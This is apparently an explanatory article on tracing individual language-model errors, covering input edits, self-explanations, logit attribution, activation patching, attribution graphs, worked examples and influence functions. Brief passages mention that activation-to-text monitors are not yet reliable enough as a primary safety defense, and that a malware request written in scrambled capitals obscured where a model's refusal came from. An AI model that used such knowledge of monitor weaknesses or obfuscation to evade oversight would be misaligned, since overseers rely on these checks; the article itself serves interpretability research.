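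Karvonen and colleagues automated these investigations from start to finish, including the one on randomNum. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 flags unexpected behavior. The same model then tests roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, including some meant to rule out rival explanations. A separate model answers the same yes-or-no question about every response, so the rates before and after an edit are comparable. Each investigation costs about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

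CHIVE only investigates behavior that appears in at least 30% of responses to a prompt. An error can be rare across a task and still meet this threshold if the model repeats it whenever it is given a particular input. Errors that occur only occasionally on the same input require many more samples. If an error occurs in 3% of responses, there is a 40% chance that 30 responses in a row will be correct even after an edit to the input that has no effect.

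### A worked example

Suppose a model reads: "The museum is closed on Mondays. Priya visited on the first Tuesday of March. Was the museum open that day?" The correct answer is "yes", but the model's logit for "no" is 0.6 higher than its logit for "yes". These invented margins illustrate what five edits might do when "yes" remains the correct answer.

| Edit | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | −0.6 |
| "Priya" becomes "Elena" | −0.5 |
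| "March" becomes "April" | −0.7 |
| "first" becomes "second" | +1.2 |
| "Mondays" becomes "Sundays" | +0.8 |
| Rewritten as "The museum opens every day but Monday. Priya went on a Tuesday. Was it open?" | +2.9 |

Changing the name or the month moves the margin by only 0.1, while changing "first" moves it by 1.8 and changing "Mondays" moves it by 1.4. So the model would have answered correctly if either word alone had been changed and the rest of this prompt kept the same. One explanation that fits both results is that "first" before a weekday triggers the model's association with Monday, the first day of the week and the day the museum is closed.

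The table doesn't establish that idea. "Second" might have helped for an unrelated reason, and the rewrite changed so much that we can't credit its large margin to any one word. We also can't conclude that names never matter, because we tried only one replacement.

### When a successful edit misleads

Many edits can repair the same error, as "second" and "Sundays" both did here. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accept this and recommend reporting several varied counterfactuals. They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves a variable unchanged is not evidence that the variable was irrelevant. When two edits each work, the error may depend on a combination of the things they changed, so it is worth looking for an explanation that accounts for both. Failed edits also help rule out some explanations.

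An edit can also change several things at once, or produce text unlike anything the model normally sees. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell point to a parallel with adversarial perturbations, tiny changes that make a classifier mislabel an image, seemingly by moving it slightly outside the range of real images. A nonsensical prompt that produces the right answer may be equally uninformative. The best remedy is to change one thing at a time, then repeat the change in a different way. Karvonen and colleagues describe each edit by its intent, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and have another agent carry it out from scratch. About 90% of the edits had the same effect. A further check for edits that changed more than one thing removed about another 10%.

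Near the decision boundary, almost any edit can change the answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B use people's age and education to predict whether they earned over $50,000, with 50 wordings of the same question. The predictions were stable across wordings except in a narrow band around the boundary. If an error lies in such a band, the first edit someone tries may well fix it, and a plausible explanation based on that edit could be entirely wrong.

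As a control, we can apply the same edit to inputs that the model gets right by an equally small margin. Suppose we have 20 museum questions containing "first" that the model gets wrong, with margins between −1 and 0, and 20 that it gets right, with margins between 0 and 1. If changing "first" to "second" repairs ten of the errors and breaks ten of the correct answers, the edit is moving margins up or down at random. If it repairs 18 and breaks one, it consistently raises them.

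Even a consistent improvement could partly be a selection effect. The average margin on a task that the model almost always gets right is well above zero, so an input with a margin of −0.6 is unusual. Changing any of the details that made it unusual will tend to raise the margin. To see how much of the improvement comes from this, we can make a similar edit that doesn't involve the suspected cause, such as changing "third" to "second" in inputs that the model answers correctly by a small margin. If their margins rise just as much, the word "first" probably had no special effect.

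### Predicting what happens on new inputs

A stricter test is whether the explanation correctly predicts the model's answers to new inputs. If the model fails because it associates "first" with Monday, it should tend to fail on "the first Thursday of June" when a library is closed on Mondays, but do better on "the third Thursday" or when the library is closed on Wednesdays. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. They usually test it by showing an observer the model's original answer and asking the observer to predict the model's answer to a related question, with and without the explanation.

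Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

$$\text{normalized gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

$A$ is the share of the model's answers that the observer predicts correctly. If an explanation raises $A$ from 80% to 84%, the normalized gain is 20%.

One study asked 18 models to explain their own answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five models, some of them among the 18, then predicted each model's answers for cases that differed in one or two details. Every model's explanations improved these predictions, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue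 straight into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women in the scenario swapped places, it chose to swerve and hit the men.

The type of explanation makes a large difference. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested several types on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered pairs of questions about the same passage, and GPT-5-mini was the observer.

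| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in predicting the second answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential word in the passage | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Much of the gain from written reasoning came from information about the passage, not about the particular model. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.

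People may gain less from explanations than they think. In an earlier study by the same researchers, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but increased their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

These averages can also be high for a model that rarely errs, even if its explanations don't help. If the model is right 99% of the time, an observer can predict 99% of its answers by solving each question and ignoring the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found signs of this shortcut even in tests where half of the model's answers were wrong. On several datasets, language models predicted over 70% of another model's answers when they knew only the task and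 the possible labels. Adding explanations usually changed few of their predictions.

An observer who always gave the correct label would have scored 50% on these tests, so observers who scored 70% must have matched at least 40% of the errors. Some of the labels may have been ambiguous, or different models may make similar mistakes. Either way, predicting an error does not by itself show that the explanation was useful. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra errors in such tests. The observer's score without the explanation must also be measured on the same set of errors.

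### Models' accounts of their own errors

Asking a model what went wrong may not be enough to explain its error. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether six models could match three handwritten exam answers to the people who wrote them, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written in a formal, cautious style, and most models often attributed that answer to one of the adults. After learning the truth, one model mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. That model also had the lowest accuracy in the basic version of the test, 23%, and the highest average confidence, 88%.

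The model may well have been right that it was stereotyping, and we would expect a model that stereotypes heavily to do badly on this test. Lee's result shows only that a convincing account of an error isn't evidence of good judgment. The study also used only three texts, so it couldn't test whether the accounts predicted the models' errors on other writing.

A more testable question is what change to the input would have changed the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues (2025) asked this of seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3. The models usually proposed edits that did change their answers, but the edits were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer, the models tended to propose edits that were too small to do so. On the income questions, the share of edits that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found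 the smallest working edit only 15% of the time.

Larger models seem to be better at proposing successful edits. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models with 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters and found that each doubling in size raised the share of successful edits by about 12 percentage points. Having the model identify its key reasons first made the edits smaller and closer to what people considered relevant, but didn't consistently make them more successful. An edit that looks sensible to a person therefore may not affect the model's output, but running the model on the edited input to check is usually quick.

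Researchers disagree on whether models have special insight into their own behavior. In the 2026 study of 18 models, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations had a normalized gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change a model's behavior, and found that neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other did after training on the same data. Even if the advantage is real, it is small, so another capable model's explanation may be nearly as useful.

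Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether interpretability tools help. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation with Gemma-3-27B and estimated the probability that a given edit would substantially change Gemma's behavior. With the conversation alone, its AUC was 0.814. AUC here is the chance that it rates an edit that matters above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. It scored slightly lower, between 0.808 and 0.812, with each of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into features; a model that describes the activity in words; and a model that answers questions about it.

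The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely the connection between them. Among edits that changed the behavior, the verbal descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. All three tools only read the model's activity. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering, which change that activity, because using them comes close to running the experiment whose result Opus was supposed to predict.

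## Tracing one wrong output through the model's internals

Editing the input can show which words an error depends on, but not how the model got from those words to the wrong answer. To find out, researchers examine the model's internal activity on the run that failed. Several methods work on a single input. They often produce a plausible account, but it is harder to check whether that account is true.

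### Splitting the margin among components

Since the residual stream is a running sum and each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in its final state, we can split the margin into one contribution per component. This method is called direct logit attribution. Let $o_c$ be what component $c$ added at the last position, counting the original input as a component. Let $u_k$ be the weights that turn the final state into the logit of token $k$, and let $s$ be the number that the last normalization step divided by on this run. If $y$ is the correct answer and $r$ is its strongest rival, then, apart from constant terms,

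$$m(x)=\sum_c \frac{(u_y-u_r)\cdot o_c}{s}$$

Components with positive terms pushed toward the correct answer, and components with negative terms pushed toward the rival.

In the invented museum example, the model wrongly answered "no" about the "first Tuesday of March", with a margin of −0.6, but correctly answered "yes" about the "second Tuesday", with a margin of +1.2. Suppose the two margins break down as follows:

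| Component | "First" (wrong) | "Second" (right) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head A | +1.9 | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| Attention head B | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| MLP layer 20 | −1.7 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Everything else | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| **Margin** | **−0.6** | **+1.2** | **−1.8** |

On the failing question, the margin would be +1.1 without MLP layer 20's contribution and +0.3 without head B's. Either contribution is therefore enough to turn a positive margin negative, and this question alone doesn't distinguish them. Between the successful and failing questions, the margin differs by 1.8. The MLP layer accounts for 1.6 of that difference, while head B contributes the same amount to both margins.

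This breakdown covers only what each component wrote directly to the output. MLP layer 20 may have been responding to something that an earlier attention head brought in, and that head would score near zero. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) found that a feature's direct contribution predicted the effect of ablating it much less well than a measure that included indirect routes.

The method can also reveal less in some models than in others. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) applied it to prompts that set a known fact against a false statement. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first 15 layers appeared to have almost no effect on either answer, and the last layer supplied about half of both logits. Ablating the highest-ranked heads suggested that either the method had missed the heads that mattered or the work was spread across too many heads for a few to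 stand out.

### Copying activity from a run that succeeded

Activation patching measures indirect effects as well. To study an error, we replace one component's activity $a_c$ on the failing input $x$ with its activity $a'_c$ on a similar input $x'$ that the model got right. The share of the gap that this closes is

$$R_c=\frac{m(x;\,a_c\leftarrow a'_c)-m(x)}{m(x')-m(x)}$$

A value of 0 means the patch left the margin unchanged, and a value of 1 means it raised the margin to that of the successful run. Suppose patching MLP layer 20 in the museum example raises the margin from −0.6 to +0.9, for an $R_c$ of 0.83. Patching a head in layer 12, which contributed almost nothing directly, raises it from −0.6 to +0.8, for an $R_c$ of 0.78. The two values add up to more than 1, so they can't be separate shares of the cause. More likely, the head passes on some information about "first" and the MLP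 layer acts on it.

The two inputs should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. They should also differ in only one respect, because patching carries over every difference between them. If the successful question also had a different name and month, we wouldn't know which change the patched component was responding to. Patching also can't reveal a weakness that both runs share. For example, head B lowers the margin by 0.9 in both museum questions, so patching it has no effect on the margin.

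Patching in the other direction, by copying activity from the failing run into the successful one, is also useful. If patching a component repairs the failing run but doesn't break the successful one, the model may have another route to the right answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a related finding, the hydra effect, in which ablating an apparently important component changes little because other routes produce the same behavior.

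Patching every component separately takes many runs. A 15-token sentence in GPT-2 small has 2,160 combinations of head and position. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all of these effects at once:

$$m(x;\,a_c\leftarrow a'_c)-m(x)\;\approx\;(a'_c-a_c)\cdot\nabla_{a_c}m(x)$$

The gradient measures how fast the margin changes as the component's activity begins to change, and the formula assumes that this rate stays constant until the activity reaches $a'_c$. Computing the estimates takes one run on each input and one backward pass. They can be badly wrong when the margin changes nonlinearly, for example when an attention head abruptly shifts its weight from one word to another. Such a shift may be what causes an error, so the estimates are best used to choose which components to actually patch.

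### Attribution graphs

Patching shows which components matter, but an attention head or MLP layer may do many unrelated things. An attribution graph breaks the computation into features, which are easier to interpret. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* introduced an early version of the approach on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer. It is trained to produce the same output from the same input, but it has many more units, only a few of which are active at a time.

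Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. With $h'_\ell$ for the residual stream where layer $\ell$'s features read it, the feature activities $a_\ell$ and the approximate MLP output $\hat{y}_\ell$ are

$$a_\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_\ell h'_\ell),\qquad \hat{y}_\ell=\sum_{j\le \ell}W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{j\to\ell}\,a_j$$

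JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{y}_\ell$ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

Replacing the MLP layers with the features gives a replacement model. In tests on a small 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues included only prompts that the original model answered correctly with a probability below 80%, so this figure doesn't measure how well the replacement reproduces errors.

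A "local" replacement model for studying one prompt fixes the attention patterns and normalization at their values from the original run. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP layer's output, it adds an error term to make up the difference. The local model then gives exactly the same logits as the original, so it makes the same mistake on a failing prompt however little its features explain.

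With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simple to calculate. If a source feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and the weight of its connections to a target feature $t$ is $w_{s\to t}$, the strength of the edge between them is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The strengths of all the edges into a feature add up to its total input. This extends direct logit attribution backward through the model by breaking down each feature's input in the same way as the margin. The full graph may have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the parts that most influence the output. By default, this removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behavior explained.

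### What an attribution graph leaves out

An error term has no inputs in the graph, so nobody can trace it further back or interpret it. In one example from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the prompt, and the rest began at error terms. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, which hid where the refusal came from. Ameisen and colleagues note that transcoders probably do worse on text unlike their training data. Error terms may therefore make up more of the graph when a rare error occurs on unusual text.

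The graph also doesn't show why an attention head attended to one token rather than another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and that a head copied it. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission made the graph "essentially useless". It could be a serious problem for the IOI error, because a graph might show "Courtney" passing through a head to the output without showing why the head didn't attend to "Sara".

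Inactive features don't appear in the graph, though an error may occur because a feature failed to activate. To find such a feature, researchers have to compare the prompt with a similar one on which it is active.

Even a complete graph describes the replacement model, which may compute the same output differently from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes inside the 18-layer model and its local replacement, the effects were similar one layer later but increasingly different after that. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed, in a toy model whose workings were known, that a cross-layer transcoder can represent a multi-step computation as a set of one-step shortcuts. The penalty that keeps most features inactive can encourage this. Researchers should therefore treat the graph as a source of hypotheses and test them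 by changing activity in the original model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimated that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but said this was hard to measure precisely and even their successes captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The estimate covers all kinds of prompts, and the share could be lower for errors, where there may be no sensible sequence of steps. When the method works, a trained person can usually understand a graph in one or two hours, not including the experiments to confirm what it shows. Other groups have since built their own versions, and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list supported open models, such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

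### A made-up answer about a paper

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. But when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors, the model said it couldn't confidently name one.

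The researchers had already studied how the model decides whether to answer, using questions about which sport a person plays. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default in any conversation with a user, and unfamiliar names strengthen it. For a famous name such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features activate and suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the "known entity" and "known answer" features, so the model declines.

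This suggested that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features even though the model couldn't name one of Karpathy's papers. Lindsey and colleagues found three results that support this:

1. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active on the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly.
2. When they inhibited those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper.
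3. When they activated the same features on the Batson prompt, where they had been inactive, the model made up an answer.

The Batson prompt provides much stronger evidence than a repair alone, because the same features differ between a failure and a similar success, and changing them can both remove the error and create it. If this account is correct, the model should also invent papers for other researchers whose names it recognizes but whose work it doesn't know well.

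Some results fit this explanation less well. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make the model decline. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Changes that large can produce effects that the features' normal activity would not.

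The account explains only why the model answered at all. Lindsey and colleagues didn't trace why it chose that paper over other famous ones. They regard the choice as a reasonable guess, because Karpathy is known for deep learning and the paper is famous in that field.

### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

In 2024 several language models said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, examined the error in Llama-3.1-8B with a tool that groups active neurons by theme, and found neurons associated with Bible verses and with dates such as September 11. When the researchers suppressed such neurons, the model gave the right answer. September 11 comes after September 8, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so the result suggests that the model was treating the numbers as dates or verses.

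The explanation is plausible, but so are others. Software version 9.11 also comes after version 9.8, so if the active neurons had been associated with software, an explanation based on version numbers would have been equally plausible. Suppressing the neurons corrected the answer, which shows that they affected it. To show that they made the model read the numbers as verses, we would need further evidence, such as more errors on pairs that look like verse numbers than on pairs that don't.

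*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) repaired the same error in the same model by changing the activity of attention heads instead. Both repairs could act on one mechanism at different points, or either could simply push the model toward "9.8", and we can't determine which from their success alone.

A user of the Transluce tool described a similar repair in a comment on the lab's announcement. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no letter r. The user found that a group of neurons related to currency and Indian cities was active, perhaps because "Rs" abbreviates rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, the model correctly counted two. This is a single anecdote, and the user didn't report testing other neurons or other words.

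Testing a similar question would help in both cases. If suppressing the neurons merely favors "9.8", the model should now get "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.91?" wrong. If suppressing them stops the model from reading decimals as verses, it should get both questions right.

### Web agents that invent page elements

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applies many of these methods to a more realistic failure. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, they gave the model a description of the page and a list of available actions, and told it to choose only from the list. They counted any action not on the list as hallucinated. In one case, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site and tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have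 clicked a "Shop" link.

Of the 2,071 actions, 32.6% (about 675) were hallucinated, so this isn't a rare error. Having that many failures to examine instead of one should make the error easier to study.

The researchers first looked for the components responsible. Multiplying one MLP layer's output by ten or adding noise to a head's activity could turn a valid action into an invalid one, but the resulting errors were unlike the ones they wanted to explain. With these changes, the model produced strings of meaningless characters, whereas its natural hallucinations were sensible requests for something that didn't exist, such as "Search make, model, or keyword".

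They then changed several components at once, in more than 40 combinations. They also tried steering. They trained a probe to distinguish hallucinated from valid actions, then pushed the model's activity toward the "valid" side as it began to write which page element to use.

| Change to the model | Hallucinations fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Triple the ten heads with the largest measured effects, halve three MLP layers | 4.4% | 3.5% |
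| Triple all heads in layer 22, halve MLP layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Steer, with actions listed in the original format | 85.4% | 7% |
| Steer, with actions in a numbered list | 58.1% | 7% |

The 8.9% in the second row was the best result of all the combinations tried, so that combination would probably do somewhat worse on new data. Steering did far better, but it lost much of its effect when the researchers replaced the original JSON list with a numbered list, so the direction they had found depended partly on how the prompt presented the actions. The steering percentages are consistent with samples of only about 30 to 45 actions (85.4% is 35 out of 41), so the exact rates are uncertain.

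The same steering would do harm if the error were rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and gets 100 wrong. If steering fixed 85% of the errors but broke 7% of the correct answers, it would repair 85 answers and spoil 693, raising the error rate from 1% to about 7%.

Aghzal and colleagues also tried to find which part of the prompt was responsible. They took cases where the model had written "Search", scrambled its internal activity on one part of the prompt, and then restored the original activity one piece at a time. Scrambling the action list reduced the probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with about 0.68 after scrambling either of two other parts. Restoring the residual stream in layer 27 brought back 0.36. But layer 27 is the last layer, so this mostly put back an answer the model had already worked out, and didn't show where the model had gone wrong or which property of the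 list mattered.

The relevant part of the input also varied between steps. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same page element earlier in the task, so it could copy that element from its record of past actions even when the researchers scrambled the list. Correct actions that look the same can therefore have different causes, which averaging over them would hide.

Pairing failures with similar successes, as patching requires, was also difficult. The researchers removed individual valid actions from the list and reran the model each time. Only 38% of these removals produced a hallucination, presumably because the model often chose another valid action. By the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same page element only 28% of the time. The two runs were often on different pages, so the researchers could no longer meaningfully copy activity between them.

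In the study, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted hallucinations with an AUC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts activity in the middle of the model into token scores as if it were the final layer. In the later layers, hallucinated actions converged on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", often passing through the Chinese word for "search". The model seems to settle on a general plan that the page doesn't support. These results show how the error develops, but not why the model follows the list on one page and ignores it on another.

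### Why a repair is not yet an explanation

An intervention can correct an error without explaining it. For example, adding 1 to the correct answer's logit fixes every error where that logit is less than 1 below the highest logit, but doesn't show why any of them occurred. Steering may likewise override the cause of an error without identifying it, if it pushes the model's activity toward a region where outputs are usually valid.

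An explanation should identify what differed between the failing run and similar successful ones, and show how that difference led to the wrong answer. It should also imply something we can check on other inputs. The account of the Karpathy error partly meets this standard, because it identifies a difference from the Batson prompt and shows that changing it affects the output. The 9.11 account includes a repair and a plausible explanation, but the repair doesn't test whether the explanation is correct. The web-agent study has a strong repair but doesn't explain what triggers each hallucination.

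An explanation can also be correct without leading to a good repair. If a hundred components each contribute a little to an error, changing a few of them may not fix it. The 8.9% result therefore doesn't show that the heads in layer 22 are irrelevant. Aghzal and colleagues found that these heads differed more between valid and hallucinated actions than the heads in any other layer, and concluded that they are part of a mechanism spread across many components.

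### Controls for a single case

When an error has a small negative margin, many unrelated changes to the model can repair it by accident. If ablating one head turns a margin of −0.1 positive, we should also ablate many heads chosen at random from similar layers and count how many do the same. If 30 out of 100 random heads also repair the error, there is little reason to single out the first one. For steering, the equivalent test is to push the model's activations equally far in random directions. If we found a component by searching for the largest effect, we should compare it with the best result of an equally large search among random ones, because the best of 144 heads will look impressive even if none of them matters much.

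**Randomized models.** The title of Méloux and colleagues' paper refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods showed brain activity that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content, because the analysis involved many comparisons without correction for chance. Interpretability methods can fail in a similar way. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 movie reviews through a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Several patterns in its activity were significantly correlated with whether the reviews were positive, and a probe predicted this with better-than-chance accuracy.

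The random network hadn't learned anything about movies, but its activity still differed from word to word, and a probe can learn to use those differences. Other researchers have found plausible features and circuits in random networks. Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on randomized copies of the model and checking whether the real one gives a clearly stronger result. If training made no difference, the chance that the real model would score higher than all of 19 randomized copies is 1 in 20.

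Researchers can use a randomized model to test the tools used in an explanation, even though it can't do the task and so has no rare error to trace. In the web-agent study, probes at the start of the page element's description gave a strong signal even at layer 0, before the model had done much computation. Some of that signal probably came from the text itself, and a probe on a randomized copy would show how much.

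Méloux and colleagues call this test "a very low bar". They think the underlying problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations, and exhaustive studies of small models have found such cases. Passing the test shows that a result depends on what the model learned, but the explanation could still be wrong.

The same analysis should also give a different result on similar inputs that the model gets right. For example, someone might attribute the museum error to a feature for Monday that was active on the failing question. If that feature is just as active on ten similar questions that the model answers correctly, it can't explain the failure by itself. Researchers can guard against wishful thinking by giving an analyst the internal activity from several runs without saying which one failed. If the analyst finds an equally convincing "cause of the error" in the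 successful runs, the method is probably too flexible to explain this error.

### Translating internal activity into text

Some newer tools describe a model's internal activity in words, so a researcher doesn't have to interpret features one by one. Barez and colleagues group them with the logit lens and other methods for reading activity partway through a model. Patchscopes inserts activity into another run of a language model and interprets the activity from that run's output. LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activity, and the Activation Oracles that Anthropic described in December 2025 take the same approach.

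Neuronpedia, an open-source interpretability platform, offers two more methods, both from 2026. Natural Language Autoencoders, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues, learn to compress a model's internal activity into a written description and then reconstruct the activity from that text. The Jacobian Lens, by Gurnee and colleagues, uses gradients to estimate which words a given activity makes the model more likely to produce.

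These tools could be very helpful at the start of an investigation. A description that mentioned Bible verses during the 9.11 question would suggest something to test. But as with probes, finding something in the model's activity doesn't show that it caused the error. Such descriptions also didn't improve Claude Opus 4.8's predictions in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues. Méloux and colleagues warn that written explanations are especially prone to false positives, since any number of plausible stories can fit one output.

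In the 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey described translating activity into text as tractable and wrote that such tools are forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A monitor can be useful even if many of its descriptions are wrong, because it only has to flag suspicious cases for someone to check. Someone explaining a single error has just one case, so a wrong description could misdirect the whole investigation. The description needs the same tests as any other hypothesis, starting with whether changing the activity it describes changes the answer.

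## Tracing an error to the training data

Training shaped every component that produced an error, so we can also ask which training examples are responsible. We say a set of examples caused the error if the model would have given the right answer had it been trained without them.

*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) describes a classifier that mislabeled a movie review as negative. The review praised the film for making "something far richer" out of a plot about sex, drugs and show tunes. According to the paper's method, removing one training example would have reversed the prediction. That example was a negative review complaining of a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", which shares little with the mislabeled review besides a few words.

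Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, call this problem error tracing. If $\mathcal{A}(D)$ is the model that training produces from data $D$, the task is to find a set of examples $U$ such that

$$\mathcal{A}(D)(x)\neq y \quad\text{but}\quad \mathcal{A}(D\setminus U)(x)=y$$

where $y$ is the correct answer on input $x$. Several different sets may qualify, just as several edits to an input can repair the same error.

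### The influence function

Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, the effect of removing a training example. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $L(z,\theta)$ its loss on example $z$, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ some extra weight $\epsilon$:

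$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)\right]$$

With $\epsilon=0$ this is the original model, and $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes $z$ completely. At a minimum, the gradient (the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight) is zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla L(z_i,\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon))=0$$

Since this holds for every small $\epsilon$, its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is also zero. At $\epsilon=0$, that gives

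$$H\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how the slopes change as the weights move. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples keep $z$ from moving the weights far.

The last step converts a change in the weights into a change in the output. For an error, the natural output to measure is the margin $m(x)$. Multiplying by its gradient and setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ gives the estimated effect of removing $z$:

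$$\Delta m(x)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla m(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

If the margin is −0.6 and the estimate is +0.8, the formula predicts that removing $z$ would correct the answer.

Many studies measure the loss on the test input instead of the margin, and this choice affects the result. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier simple enough that they could compute the effects exactly. Ranking training examples by their effect on the margin gave a substantially different order from ranking them by their effect on the loss.

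### An example with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and predicts $\theta x$, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$. Three training points have $x=1$ and $y=1$, and a fourth has $x=2$ and $y=-2$. We ask whether $y$ is positive at $x=1$, and the correct answer is yes.

The best weight is $\sum xy/\sum x^2=(3-4)/(3+4)=-1/7$, or about −0.14, so the model wrongly outputs "no". Without the fourth point, the weight is 1 and the model outputs "yes".

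To get the approximation, we need the fourth point's gradient, $x(\hat\theta x-y)=2(-2/7+2)=24/7$, and the Hessian, which is the average of $x^2$, or 7/4. The estimated change is

$$\frac14\cdot\frac47\cdot\frac{24}7=\frac{24}{49}\approx0.49$$

This predicts a new weight of 0.35. The sign is right, so the formula predicts the flip, but the true change is more than twice the predicted change.

If the fourth point had $y=-5$, the formula would fail to predict the flip. The original weight would be −1 and the estimated change 0.86, so the predicted weight would be −0.14, which gives the same wrong answer. The actual weight after removing the point would still be 1.

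The estimate is too small because the Hessian still includes the point we are removing. For least squares with one weight, the true change is the estimate divided by $1-h$, where $h=x^2/\sum x^2$ is the point's share of the total curvature. Here $h$ is 4/7. In a large dataset, $h$ is usually tiny, but it is largest for unusual points, which are also plausible causes of rare errors.

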